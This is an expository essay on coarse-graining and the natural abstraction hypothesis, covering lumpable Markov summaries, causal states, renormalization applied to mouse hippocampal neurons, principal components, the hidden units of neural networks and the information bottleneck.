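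Suppose we record only k, the number of balls in the left urn. At the next step, k falls by one with probability k/100 and otherwise rises by one. These probabilities are the same whichever k balls are in the urn, so knowing the full microstate does not improve the forecast of k.

A grouping of microstates is lumpable if, for any two microstates x and y in the same group and for every group G,

P(next state in G | x) = P(next state in G | y)

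Chakraborty (2026) explains in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* that, by a theorem of Kemeny and Snell, the groups form a Markov chain of their own from every starting distribution if and only if this condition holds. A lumpable summary can be very small. In the long run, k has an entropy of about 4.4 bits, while the urn's microstate has 100 bits.

Many groupings fail. Suppose we record only whether the left urn holds more than half of the balls. If it holds 51, it has a 51% chance of losing its majority at the next step, but if it holds 80, it has no chance. Knowing that it has a majority is therefore not enough to forecast whether the majority will last.

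### Two independent bits

Suppose a system consists of two bits, A and B, that flip independently. At each step, A flips with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5, so all four states are equally likely in the long run. Each bit is a lumpable summary because its chance of flipping doesn't depend on the other bit. A XOR B is also lumpable, because it changes when exactly one bit flips, which has the same probability from every state.

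If a summary of this kind changes with probability p, its current value gives 1 − H(p) bits of information about its next value, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

| Flip probabilities | A | B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.1, B: 0.5 | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A: 0.1, B: 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.32 bits |

In the first row, B and A XOR B are self-contained only because nothing predicts them, not even the microstate. If we also require a summary to predict something, A is the only one of the three that qualifies.

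In the second row A and B tie, and A XOR B also predicts something. Of the 15 ways to group four states, seven are lumpable at these rates, including keeping all the states separate and putting them all together. Another of the seven is the number of ones, which treats 01 and 10 as the same state and predicts 0.69 bits. The dynamics therefore narrows the choice to seven groupings without singling one out. Choosing whichever summary predicts the most bits wouldn't help, because no summary can predict more than the full microstate, which predicts 1.06 bits.

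All seven groupings come from symmetries. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) shows that, in general, if rearranging the microstates leaves every transition probability unchanged, then the grouping that puts together states the rearrangement turns into one another is lumpable. Here, flipping B gives the summary A, flipping both bits gives A XOR B, and swapping the two bits gives the number of ones. In the urn, renumbering the balls gives k.

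### Renaming the states

Replacing two bits with the first bit and their XOR could create or destroy a natural latent, but not a lumpable summary. The transition probabilities form a matrix with a row and a column for each microstate, and a reversible recoding renames the rows and columns without changing the numbers. If we describe the system by A and C = A XOR B, then B becomes A XOR C, which still predicts 0.53 bits in the second row of the table.

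The same reasoning applies to the centre of mass and the separation of two particles, without any rule about which recodings are local. Adding a copy of A as a third variable creates no new microstates, so the table stays the same, whereas an extra copy could change what survived Wentworth's resampling. This answers the part of Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection that concerns the list of variables.

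The recoding must be the same at every step. If it could vary, we could label each state of a deterministic, reversible system by the microstate the system started in. The label would then never change, so every grouping would be self-contained.

### From observations to causal states

Most observers see only a few measurements, not the microstate. Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, start from those measurements. They use computational mechanics, a theory developed by the physicist James Crutchfield and others for finding the smallest model that could generate a series of observations. Two histories of observations, h and h′, belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

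P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

Suppose someone records only the position of a particle that moves at constant velocity. The latest position doesn't determine the next one, but the last two do, because the distance between them gives the velocity. Each causal state therefore corresponds to a position and a velocity, even though velocity was never recorded.

Causal states group histories as coarsely as possible while keeping all the information the histories contain about future observations. This grouping is unique, except for how it assigns histories with zero probability. The causal states form a Markov chain, even when the observations do not.

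Shalizi and Moore wanted to settle whether macrostates are subjective. They point out that if entropy only measured ignorance, an ice cube would melt when someone knew little enough about it. But purely objective macrostates should allow only one correct level of description, and more than one works for a fluid. Thermodynamics describes it by a few totals and averages, and hydrodynamics describes it by densities at each place.

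Their answer is that the observer chooses what to measure and predict, and the dynamics determines everything after that. The observer works out the causal states and compares them with the original measurements:

- They may already match, as with the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium.
- The measurements may leave something out. A magnet's response to a field depends on the fields applied to it earlier, but someone who also measures its current magnetisation can ignore that history.
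- The measurements may include a useless distinction. In some liquid crystals the rod-shaped molecules have identical ends. An observer who records which end points up gets a random answer that predicts nothing.

Different variables may fill the same gap. Given the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, adding either its temperature or its number of molecules produces the same macrostates.

Different starting measurements generally lead to different causal states. In the system where both bits flip with probability 0.1, one observer might record A and another B. Each would have a complete set of causal states and no reason to measure the other bit, yet their summaries would share no information. According to Shalizi and Moore, physics determines the answer to each question but not which questions to ask.

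The dynamics can still lead an observer from an awkward question to a better summary. Suppose an observer wants to know only whether both bits are 1. The probability that both will be 1 at the next step is 0.81 if both are 1 now, 0.09 if only one is, and 0.01 if neither is. The observer therefore has to track the number of ones to forecast as well as possible.

### Levels within levels

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare self-contained summaries to software, whose results don't depend on the state of each electron in the computer. They call a summary informationally closed if

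I(past microstates; future of the summary | past of the summary) = 0

This allows the forecast to use the summary's history as well as its present value. For example, a system might cycle through the states a, b, c and d while an observer sees only whether it is in the first pair or the second. One observation doesn't show whether the system is about to change pairs, but two in a row identify the exact state, so the summary is informationally closed but not lumpable.

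Another of their examples shows a limit of working from observations alone. It is equivalent to a series of fair coin tosses in which the microstate contains both the current toss and the next one, but the observer sees only the current toss. The observations look like pure noise, so they have a single causal state, and Shalizi and Moore's procedure stops there. Yet the microstate determines the next observation exactly, so the summary isn't informationally closed. The observer couldn't discover this from the observations.

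Rosas and colleagues prove that the closed summaries of a system form a lattice, a hierarchy ordered from fine to coarse. They describe a walker that moves at random on a network and usually stays within one tightly connected community of nodes. If the network has two communities of ten nodes and three of twenty, the walker's current community is a closed summary, and so is the size of that community, which is a coarser summary. Two summaries can also both be closed without either being a coarser version of the other.

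They also notice that pure noise is closed, and as a remedy they propose first grouping the microstates into the causal states of the whole system, then looking for lumpable groupings of those. When B flips with probability 0.5, its present value makes no difference to the future, so the causal states are just the two values of A. That leaves A as the only level besides the trivial one that groups all the states together. When both bits flip with probability 0.1, all four microstates give different probabilities for the future, so the short list gets no shorter. In a later paper, *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), Rosas traces such hierarchies to symmetries.

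Some closed summaries would be hard to find by dividing a system up by place. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which the connections between on-off neurons store patterns. Rosas and colleagues show that the input to each neuron depends on the network's activity only through its overlap with each stored pattern. If 1,000 neurons store five patterns, the future of the five overlaps can be predicted as accurately from their current values as from the state of all 1,000 neurons. Each overlap involves every neuron. But Rosas and colleagues knew the patterns in advance, and they acknowledge that finding closed levels in data from large systems is difficult.

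### Hydrodynamic variables and slow modes

Fluids are the best-known example in physics. The Navier–Stokes equations predict a fluid's density, pressure and velocity at each point using those same quantities. Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, notes that the equations need only a few numbers from the molecular level, such as the viscosity. He adds that this independence from molecular detail is a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to explain. The classical theory of dilute gases, for instance, explains a good deal but needs quantum mechanics to get their specific heats right.

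These variables work because they track conserved quantities. Energy can leave a region only by passing to neighbouring regions, so a large hot patch cools slowly. When heat spreads by diffusion, a patch twice as wide takes four times as long to cool. A molecule's velocity, by contrast, changes at its next collision. By the time the patch's temperature has changed noticeably, collisions have randomised most other details many times over.

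Slowness also has a definition that doesn't mention space. The evolution operator T replaces any function f of the state with its expected value one step later:

(Tf)(x) = E[f(next state) | x]

For certain functions ψ, this only multiplies ψ by a constant λ, so Tψ = λψ. If λ is close to 1, ψ is a slow mode. In the urn, the expected value of k − 50 is multiplied by 0.98 at each step, as Chakraborty derives, so it halves in about 34 steps. Renaming the microstates doesn't change any λ.

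However, k isn't the only summary that fades slowly. Each ball changes urns with probability 0.01 per step, so its location is also a lumpable summary and fades by the same factor of 0.98 per step. And k alternates between odd and even at every step, so anyone who knows its parity once can predict it forever.

Shalizi and Moore propose another test, under which a coarser description emerges from a finer one if it has a higher predictive efficiency. This is the fraction of a description's information that helps to predict its future. They consider a cubic centimetre of argon whose internal energy fluctuates slightly. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict the energy a millisecond later, an efficiency of 87%. The microstate's efficiency is only about 50%, even over a nanosecond.

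By this test, thermodynamics emerges from the motion of molecules, but k does not emerge from the urn. Over one step, the urn's microstate has an efficiency of 93%, while k has an efficiency of 77%. This is because collisions quickly scramble the details of a gas while conserving its energy, whereas the balls in the urn don't interact, and k is no more durable than their individual locations.

Neither test explains why the same macrovariables work in so many systems. Shalizi and Moore ask why temperature is useful for almost everything, while the direction of the rods in a liquid crystal is useless for other systems, and say that as far as they know nobody has an answer. Part of the reason is presumably that all these systems conserve energy. A full answer would matter a great deal for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since minds that study different systems are more likely to share a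 concept that works in all of them.

### What someone still has to choose

These definitions require a set of possible states, though not a list of variables. To specify that set, someone has to decide what belongs to the system, which brings back the problem of dividing the world into subsystems. The microstates must also include everything that affects the next step, or the system won't be a Markov chain.

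Someone must also choose a time step. With a flip probability of 0.1, A's current value gives 0.53 bits of information about its value one step later but only 0.008 bits about its value ten steps later. Shalizi and Moore note that if someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, no measurement helps predict the next. The choice can also change which summary does best. If the balls in the urn move at random moments, averaging one move per unit of time, knowing whether k is odd or even gives only about 0.01 bits of information about whether it will be odd or even one unit later, instead of a full bit.

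Many systems have an obvious gap between fast and slow changes, and any time step within the gap gives much the same macrovariables. Spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials, have no such gap. Their response to a magnetic field varies with the field's frequency across sixteen orders of magnitude. Shalizi and Moore suggest summarising them by the probability of each long-lived arrangement, but which arrangements the material can reach depends on how long the observer waits.

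Lumpability is defined using only transition probabilities, but a probability measure over microstates is still hard to avoid. Under Newton's laws, each microstate has exactly one future. Suppose a gas has spread from the left half of a box to fill the whole box, and has settled down. Reversing the velocity of every molecule would leave the density and temperature unchanged everywhere, yet the gas would gather in the left half again. Two microstates with the same hydrodynamic description can therefore have very different futures, so the hydrodynamic variables don't meet the condition for lumpability exactly. They work in practice because microstates like the reversed one are extremely rare, but calling them rare requires a measure. Shalizi and Moore assume that such a system can legitimately be treated statistically, and say that their approach doesn't explain why.

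Finally, someone has to decide how much error to accept. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) notes that, for any given grouping, the exactly lumpable chains form a set of measure zero. In the two-bit system, raising B's flip probability from 0.1 to 0.11 is enough to make grouping by the number of ones inexact. The chance of moving to 11 is then 9.9% if only A is 1 and 8.9% if only B is. An observer can keep the three-value summary if a difference of one percentage point doesn't matter, but otherwise needs all four microstates.

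The size of an error also depends on how one measures it. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) compares the forecast from running the detailed system and then summarising the result with the forecast from summarising first and then running the coarse model. It measures the gap between the two forecasts by ordinary distance or by a metric suited to the task. The same gap may be negligible for one observer's task and unacceptable for another's, so the two observers could keep different summaries even if they agreed about the states, the time step and every probability.

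## What does "far away" mean where there is no space?

Wentworth's original idea was that a good summary of a system keeps the information that is relevant far away. In ordinary space we can measure distance with a ruler, but we still have to choose how far is far enough. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates this with a spinning gear. The gear's rotation speed matters to a person standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy, noise has erased the information about its speed as completely as the information about each atom's jitter. The same happens over time, since nothing at the heat death of the universe will depend on how fast the gear once turned.

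The Telephone theorem covers only the limit of infinitely many layers, so it can miss the summaries people use. Suppose a line of relays passes on two bits, and each relay gets the first bit wrong once in a million times and the second once in ten. After 20 relays, only 0.0001 bits of information about the second bit remain, while 0.92 bits about the first remain even after 10,000 relays. Anyone between those two distances would keep the first bit and drop the second, but in the limit the information about both disappears.

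The exact distance hardly matters in this example because the two error rates are so different. If the relays carried hundreds of bits, with error rates spread smoothly between one in ten and one in a million, a few more bits would be lost with every stretch of the line and no distance would stand out. *Natural Abstractions* raises the question of which case is typical, and the existing theorems don't resolve it.

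### Choosing the layers

The theorem also needs a sequence of nested Markov blankets, and different sequences through the same causal graph can preserve different information. An example in *The Telephone Theorem* shows how, although Wentworth uses it to make another point. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on, adding an independent error with every cut.

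Suppose the original's length has a standard deviation of 10 cm and each cut's error has a standard deviation of 1 cm. If each generation of strings is a layer, the errors largely average out because each generation has more strings than the last. The average length in a late generation is as informative as one measurement of the original with an error of 1 cm, so about 3.3 bits of information about the original's length remain however long the process continues.

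We could instead follow a single line of descent: a string, one of its copies, one of that copy's copies, and so on. These strings also form a nested sequence of blankets, since each separates its own descendants from everything else. But now the errors accumulate, leaving 0.5 bits after 100 copies and 0.007 after 10,000. This route through the graph therefore gives no useful summary, unlike the previous one.

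Wentworth's resampling definition of redundancy was meant to remove this dependence. Imagine a sheet of cells with 100 rows and 100 columns. Every cell in a row holds a copy of the same coin flip, and different rows have independent flips. All 100 flips survive from one side of the sheet to the other if the layers are columns, but nothing survives if the layers are rows. Resampling one cell at a time preserves all 100 flips, because the rest of the row determines the redrawn cell's value. Those flips are enough to work out what survives in either direction. *Natural Abstractions* sketches an argument that, in general, the redundant information contains the Telephone summary for every choice of blankets, but warns that nobody has turned the sketch into a full proof.

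Distance matters again when the system is finite. Resampling then tends to erase everything that isn't perfectly redundant, so someone has to choose a number of rounds, T, after which to stop. Suppose each round redraws only variables that are not neighbours of each other in the graph, using their neighbours' current values. Influence can then spread by only one step per round, so after T rounds any groups of variables at least 2T steps apart are independent, given the starting state. This result is exact, but it measures distance in steps along a graph and depends on the choice of T.

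Natural latents need neither a graph nor a number of rounds, but the choice of parts can still depend on distance. In Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, temperature, the parts are "macroscopically separated chunks" of gas. Two touching chunks would also share details about the molecules colliding at their boundary, which temperature would not account for. In his Topos Institute slides, Wentworth simply specifies which other variables count as nearby for each variable.

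### Steps in a causal graph

Genes, share prices and the units of a neural network have no locations that determine which of them are near each other. One substitute for spatial distance is the number of steps between two variables in a causal graph.

A row of bits shows what this count does and doesn't measure. Each bit copies its left-hand neighbour with a 10% chance of error, so two bits n steps apart differ with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. This gives the following mutual information.

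| Steps apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information (bits) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

In this row, the number of steps between two bits is an excellent guide to how much information they share, but only because every step loses information at the same rate. In the line of relays, ten thousand steps lose less information about the first bit than a single step loses about a bit here. The number of steps also depends on which variables someone chose to list. Leaving out every second bit halves the number of steps between the remaining bits without changing how much information they share.

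### Statistical distance

We can avoid counting steps by treating two variables as close if they share a lot of information. Suppose someone shuffles the row and gives us a thousand samples of the bits without telling us their original order. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.8 and bits two steps apart have a correlation of 0.64, a difference we can almost always detect with a thousand samples. We can therefore rebuild the row by linking the most strongly correlated pairs first and skipping any link that would close a loop. Only the row's direction remains unknown, because the correlations are the same in both directions.

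If a wire connects the two ends of a row of 20 bits and favours agreement as strongly as the existing links do, the information shared by the end bits rises from 0.00015 bits to 0.54. Judged by correlations alone, the bits now form a circle with no trace of where the row began, although the end bits are still physically 19 places apart.

The wire doesn't break the rule that physical influences are local, since the signal passes through every part of it, losing very little on the way. The bits at its two ends are one step apart in a causal graph that treats the wire as a single link, but billions of steps apart in one that lists its atoms. Statistical distance is the useful measure for predicting one end from the other. Wentworth's argument from locality explains why spatial and statistical distance usually agree, but exceptions such as wires, nerves and telephones are common enough that the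 difference matters.

### Pairing neurons by correlation

Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2019), in *Coarse Graining, Fixed Points, and Scaling in a Large Population of Neurons*, used statistical distance to coarse-grain recordings from a mouse's brain. They borrowed the approach from the renormalization group, a method in which physicists coarse-grain a system repeatedly and track how the probabilities change. Physicists usually average each variable with its neighbours in space, but this makes little sense for neurons, which can connect across the whole area under the microscope.

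The mouse ran along a virtual track while a microscope recorded 1,485 cells in its hippocampus, a region involved in navigation, for 39 minutes. The procedure had four steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between the activity of every pair of cells.
2. Pair the two most correlated cells, set them aside, pair the two most correlated of those left, and continue until all the cells have partners.
3. Replace each pair with the sum of its activity, rescaled so that the average activity when it isn't silent is 1.
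4. Repeat with the pairs, to get clusters of 4, 8, 16 and so on.

Meshulam and colleagues then asked how the statistics changed with cluster size K. They found that the probability that a whole cluster is silent was close to

P(silent) = exp(−aK^0.87)

If the cells were independent, the exponent would be 1. If each cell is silent 98% of the time, 256 independent cells would all be silent at once 0.6% of the time, compared with 8% of the time if the exponent is 0.87. The distribution of activity in clusters that weren't silent settled into a fixed shape that wasn't a bell curve, although adding up weakly correlated variables would have pushed it towards one. Larger clusters also changed more slowly. Their correlation time, which measures how long activity stays similar to itself, grew as K^0.11, so it was about 1.6 times as long for a cluster 64 times as large.

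Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons*, also checked where the paired cells were. In the first round, 21% of the cells paired with their nearest neighbour in space, whereas fewer than one in a thousand would do so by chance. But in clusters of 16 cells, the members were scattered almost as widely as randomly chosen cells. In this part of the brain, spatial and statistical distance therefore agree a little at the smallest scale and hardly at all at larger scales.

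The clusters recovered something that biologists already considered important. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire only when the animal is in a particular spot. Fewer than half of the recorded cells were place cells on this track, but after several rounds of merging nearly every cluster responded to a particular place, even though the procedure had no information about where the mouse was. This modestly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. Place cells for nearby spots tend to fire together, so a method based on correlation was likely to group them, but that didn't guarantee that merging would preserve their map of the track.

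### Principal components in place of waves

Another version of the renormalization group works with waves. Any pattern on a regular lattice is a sum of waves of different lengths, and physicists coarse-grain it by dropping the shortest waves, which they call the high-momentum ones. *PCA meets RG* (Bradde and Bialek, 2016) replaces the waves with principal components, which can be defined even for variables that have no positions in space. The first principal component is whichever weighted sum of the variables varies most, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. The next is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

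In a system that looks the same from every position, such as the circle of 20 bits, the principal components are waves. The circle's largest component weights all the bits equally and has 8.8 times the variance of a single bit. Its smallest component has weights that alternate in sign from one bit to the next, and its variance is 0.11 times that of a single bit. Dropping the components with the least variance therefore removes the fine detail, and the same rule makes sense for variables that aren't arranged in any space.

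Bradde and Bialek first look at how much variance each component has. If a few components have much more variance than the rest and account for most of the total, the system is low-dimensional and the analysis can stop. More often the variances decrease smoothly, so any cutoff between signal and detail is arbitrary. They then drop some of the components with the least variance, rebuild each variable from the remaining ones, and track how its distribution changes as they move the cutoff.

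The variances also take over a role that physics gives to the dimension of space. In standard theory, small departures from a bell curve grow under coarse-graining if space has fewer than four dimensions and fade if it has more. Let λ be the inverse of a component's variance, and suppose the density of these values is proportional to λ^(α−1) up to a cutoff Λ. To a first approximation, the strength g of the simplest departure from a bell curve then obeys

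d ln g / d ln Λ = α − 2

Coarse-graining lowers Λ, so the departure grows if α is less than 2. On a D-dimensional lattice with local interactions, α is D/2, which recovers the usual threshold of four dimensions. A system without space can therefore have an effective dimension, 2α, which one can estimate from data.

Bradde and Bialek tried this on 160 neurons in a retina responding to films of natural scenes. The variances had no obvious gap. As they dropped components, one measure of the distribution's shape almost stopped changing after about 90% were gone, and remained well above its value for a bell curve. They also analysed 2,048 assets on the New York Stock Exchange, where the method separated components dominated by sampling noise from a smaller number with real structure. *A physically inspired approach to coarse-graining transcriptomes reveals the dynamics of aging* applies the same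 procedure to gene activity.

### Do different methods find the same summary?

The two methods give different results on a row of just four bits. Pairing neighbours gives two summaries, the sum of the left pair and the sum of the right pair, which keep 90% of the total variance. The best two principal components keep 91.6%, but they are weighted sums of all four bits. The pairing is also unstable. All three links are equally strong, so in a third of samples the middle link looks strongest by chance. The middle bits are then paired, which leaves the two end bits as the other pair, and the resulting summaries keep only 83% of the variance.

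Meshulam and colleagues applied both methods to their hippocampal recordings and repeated the experiment with two more mice. Both methods produced distributions that were not bell curves and seemed to stop changing. The table lists the exponents, and its last column gives the correlation-time exponent expected if the principal components and the clusters reflect the same underlying scaling.

| Mouse | Silence | Variance | Correlation time, from clusters | Correlation time, inferred from components |
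|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.73 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

These figures treat each cell as either on or off, so they differ slightly from those in the 2019 paper. The exponents for silence agree closely. The exponents for correlation time are compatible between the two methods, but their error bars are so wide that this is only weak evidence of agreement. The variance exponent, which would be 1 for independent cells and 2 for perfectly correlated ones, differs between mice by twice as much as measurement error would explain.

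Meshulam and colleagues doubt that there is a uniquely best way to coarse-grain the neurons. They argue that this matters little for the renormalization group, which is used to find features that stay the same under any reasonable method. This is a good defence of their own work, but it helps the natural abstraction hypothesis less, because the features that recur are exponents and the shapes of distributions. The summaries, which are particular sums of neurons, differ between methods, and two mice have no neurons in common. Two scientists could therefore agree on every exponent in the table while using different variables to describe the same brain.

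### Hidden geometry and diffusion

Meshulam and colleagues also mention placing the neurons in an abstract space where more strongly correlated cells are closer together. Pairing correlated cells then starts out as ordinary local averaging in that space.

Guillermo García-Pérez, Marián Boguñá and M. Ángeles Serrano do something similar for networks, using only a list of which nodes are linked. They fit a model that gives each node a position on a circle and a popularity. Two nodes are likely to be linked if they are close together on the circle or if both are popular. They then cut the circle into blocks of consecutive nodes, merge each block into a single node, and link two blocks if any of their members were linked. They found that several real networks, including the Internet, look statistically similar after repeated rounds of this merging.

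Pablo Villegas and colleagues measure closeness by diffusion instead. Imagine putting a unit of heat on one node and letting it spread along the links. The amounts at each node after time τ are the entries of the matrix

e^(−τL)

where L, the network's Laplacian, has each node's number of links on its diagonal and −1 wherever two nodes are linked. Nodes belong together if heat has had time to spread between them. To choose τ, the method looks for times at which the diffusion's entropy changes especially quickly, since these mark the scales at which the network's structure changes.

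The two methods can group the same six nodes differently. Let a, b and c form a triangle, let d, e and f form another, and link c to d. Diffusion evens out the temperature within each triangle much faster than between them, so it groups the nodes into the two triangles. The slowest-fading difference is the one between the triangles. About 65% of it remains at τ = 1, compared with at most 5% of any other. Suppose the fitted circle puts the nodes in the order a, b, c, d, e, f. Cutting it into blocks of two gives ab, cd and ef, which breaks up both triangles and merges the two nodes that connect them. Blocks of three would give the triangles if the cuts fell in the right places, but the user has to choose the block size.

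A defender of natural abstractions could say that diffusion reveals the real structure here and the blocks of two do not. I think that is right for the two triangles, because the gap between the fast and slow rates is so large. In a network without such a gap, the diffusion time becomes as arbitrary as the block size.

### Is "near" just another word for "correlated"?

One objection to statistical distance is that it makes the hypothesis circular. Wentworth claims that only a little information about a system reaches things far away. If "far away" means "sharing little information", the claim is true by definition.

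The objection holds against that bare claim, but not against every claim that uses statistical distance. The row of 20 bits has 190 pairwise correlations. If the bits really form a row, the 19 correlations between neighbours determine the other 171. For instance, bits three steps apart must have a correlation of 0.8³, or about 0.51. Most sets of 190 correlations would fail this test, so a system that passes it has a real structure that the definition of distance did not create.

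The hippocampal results include tests of this kind. With more than a million pairs of neurons, some correlations will look strong by chance, so a procedure that picks the strongest will always find something to merge. Meshulam and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after removing the correlations between cells, and the scaling disappeared. It was also absent from simulated place cells that responded independently to the mouse's position, and from two kinds of simulated neural network. The slowing of larger clusters is a separate check, because the pairing ignored the order of events, and a sum of independent cells with the same correlation time would be no slower than a single cell.

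A result from the hippocampus counts against a simple version of Wentworth's picture. Clusters stayed correlated with one another as they grew, and the overall pattern became sharper. If the correlations had a limited range, large enough clusters would have become independent. A few principal components did not account for most of the variance, either. Even with distance defined by the correlations themselves, this system seems to have no distance beyond which only a short list of numbers still matters.

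Statistical distance can also miss a connection. No two of the three variables formed by two independent fair coin flips and their XOR share any information, so they are as far apart as possible, yet any two determine the third. Methods that compare variables only in pairs, including principal components and the merging of neurons, can't detect this dependence.

### Distance inside a neural network

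An artificial neural network computes the same function wherever a computer stores its numbers, so physical distance doesn't help summarise it. Distance could instead be measured in layers. In a simple network each layer depends only on the one before, so the layers form a chain and the Telephone theorem applies. But layers usually add no noise, and without noise, information is lost only where a layer gives the same result for different inputs. If every layer is reversible, the last one still contains all the information in the input.

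Depth is also hard to count in many modern networks, because residual connections add each layer's output to a running total instead of replacing what came before. In a network of 48 such layers, a signal can pass through all of them or none. In most language models, a word's representation can also draw directly on any earlier word within a single layer, so two words a thousand places apart in the text may be one step apart in the computation.

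We could instead compare the hidden units within a layer by their correlations, as Meshulam and colleagues did with neurons. The difficulty is that the units themselves may be arbitrary. Suppose a matrix W₁ computes the hidden values from the input and a matrix W₂ computes the output from the hidden values. For any rotation R,

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

The network on the right gives the same output for every input, but each of its hidden units is a mixture of the original ones. If two units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, rotating them by 45 degrees makes them uncorrelated, just as changing to the centre of mass and separation did for two particles.

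Principal component analysis finds the same directions however we rotate the axes, but stretching an axis can change them. The equation allows both, since it holds for any invertible matrix R. If two uncorrelated units have variances of 1 and 2, the second is the larger component. Doubling the scale of the first raises its variance to 4 and reverses the order, although the network's outputs stay the same once W₂ compensates. Bradde and Bialek set the scale by a sensible convention, giving every neuron the same variance before they started.

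Most networks have something that breaks this symmetry. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces each unit's value with zero if it is negative, so the pair (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). But if we rotate the pair anticlockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1). The only reversible linear changes that leave ReLU's effect intact are reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers, so the units it acts on are much less arbitrary than those in a purely linear layer. The running total in a residual network has no such function acting on it directly, but training can still favour particular axes. The popular optimiser Adam, for instance, scales the update to each parameter separately, so it would train a rotated copy of the network differently.

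Engineers chose ReLU and Adam mainly because they work well, not because they reveal the right parts. But once the network is built, any observer could discover its preferred units. These units still don't fully define distance, because the correlation between two units depends on the inputs. Two units might be correlated on photographs of animals but not on photographs of buildings.

The preferred units in one network also need not match those in another. *Natural Abstractions* describes the evidence as mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits, but an early comparison of separately trained networks found several features in one that were missing from another. In a later study, networks trained on a mathematical task learned different representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. A flexible enough translation could hide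 such differences, but the match might then come from the translation and not from the networks, as with the alignment maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

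## Relevant to what?

A transcript of a speech is far smaller than a recording and keeps all the words, but it is useless to someone who wants to recognise the speaker. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use this example to argue that extracting a relevant summary is an ill-posed problem until relevance is defined. Wentworth's definition relied on distance, while engineers traditionally used a distortion function, which assigns a penalty to each way of replacing a signal with something simpler. Tishby and colleagues object that choosing an arbitrary distortion function amounts to choosing arbitrary features. Their alternative, the information bottleneck, defines relevance by naming a second variable that the summary must help to predict.

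### The information bottleneck

Let X be the full state of a system, T a summary computed from X (perhaps with some randomness), and Y the relevance variable, the quantity that the summary should predict. The best summary minimises

I(X; T) − β·I(T; Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary retains about X, and the second contains the number of bits it gives about Y. We want the first number to be small and the second large. β sets how many bits about X are worth storing to gain one bit about Y, so if β is 10, it is worth storing up to ten. When β is 0, the best summary is a constant. As β grows without limit, the summary comes to contain everything that X reveals about Y. Tishby and colleagues say that the trade-off has no single right solution.

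Suppose X describes an object by two independent fair bits, its colour (red or blue) and its shape (round or square). The table gives the formula's value for β = 2, and lower values are better.

| Summary T | Bits stored | Y is the colour | Y is the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For any β above 1, the best summary keeps the colour if Y is the colour and the shape if Y is the shape. If Y were the XOR of the two bits, the best summary would be the XOR. The formula doesn't favour any of these choices of Y. Tishby and colleagues treat the joint distribution of X and Y as part of the problem statement.

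The value of β matters more when X predicts Y imperfectly. Suppose Y is a witness's report of the colour, which is wrong 10% of the time, so its correlation with the colour is 0.8. The best summary remains a constant until β reaches 1/0.8², or about 1.56. Above that, it is a noisy version of the colour, and the noise decreases as β increases.

An exact natural latent removes this dependence on β. Let X be (A, B) and Y be (A, C), where A, B and C are independent fair coins. The best summary is A for every β above 1, because each bit stored about A gives a full bit about Y, while bits stored about B give no information about Y. *Natural Abstractions* notes that redundant information is related to the bottleneck, especially to a version that minimises the entropy of T.

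Like a lumpable summary, the best summary here doesn't depend on how someone describes the states of X, but it does depend on the choice of Y, which replaces the choice of variables.

### Letting the distant surroundings decide

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, let the physical system supply Y. They coarse-grain a small block by keeping what it reveals about its surroundings. The method has five steps:

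1. Collect many samples of the whole system in equilibrium and mark off a small block.
2. Surround the block with a buffer, usually about as wide as the block, and ignore everything in it.
3. Treat what lies beyond the buffer as the environment, E, which plays the part of Y.
4. Train a neural network to compute a fixed number of bits, H, from the block so that I(H; E) is as large as possible.
5. Replace every block with its H, and repeat the procedure on the smaller system.

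They first tried it on a two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of magnetic atoms without the sideways field. Limited to one bit for each block of 2 × 2 atoms, the network learned to take a majority vote. Physicists had used the same rule, known as Kadanoff's block spin, since the 1960s. Repeating the procedure on a grid of 128 × 128 atoms located the critical temperature, below which the atoms line up, to within 1%. It also gave an estimate of 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1, for the exponent that describes how the range of correlations grows near that temperature.

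The dimer model is a harder test. Dominoes cover a grid so that every point belongs to exactly one domino, and all coverings are equally likely. The useful large-scale variables are the two components of something like an electric field, rather than the dominoes themselves, and physicists found them through a mathematical mapping that is far from obvious. Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a network that recovered the field from samples of the coverings alone. They also added pairs of tightly linked magnetic atoms as decoys. The pairs made a conspicuous regular pattern but had no connection to the dominoes or to each other, and the trained network gave them no weight. A network trained in the usual way, to reproduce the statistics of the block itself, learned quite different features.

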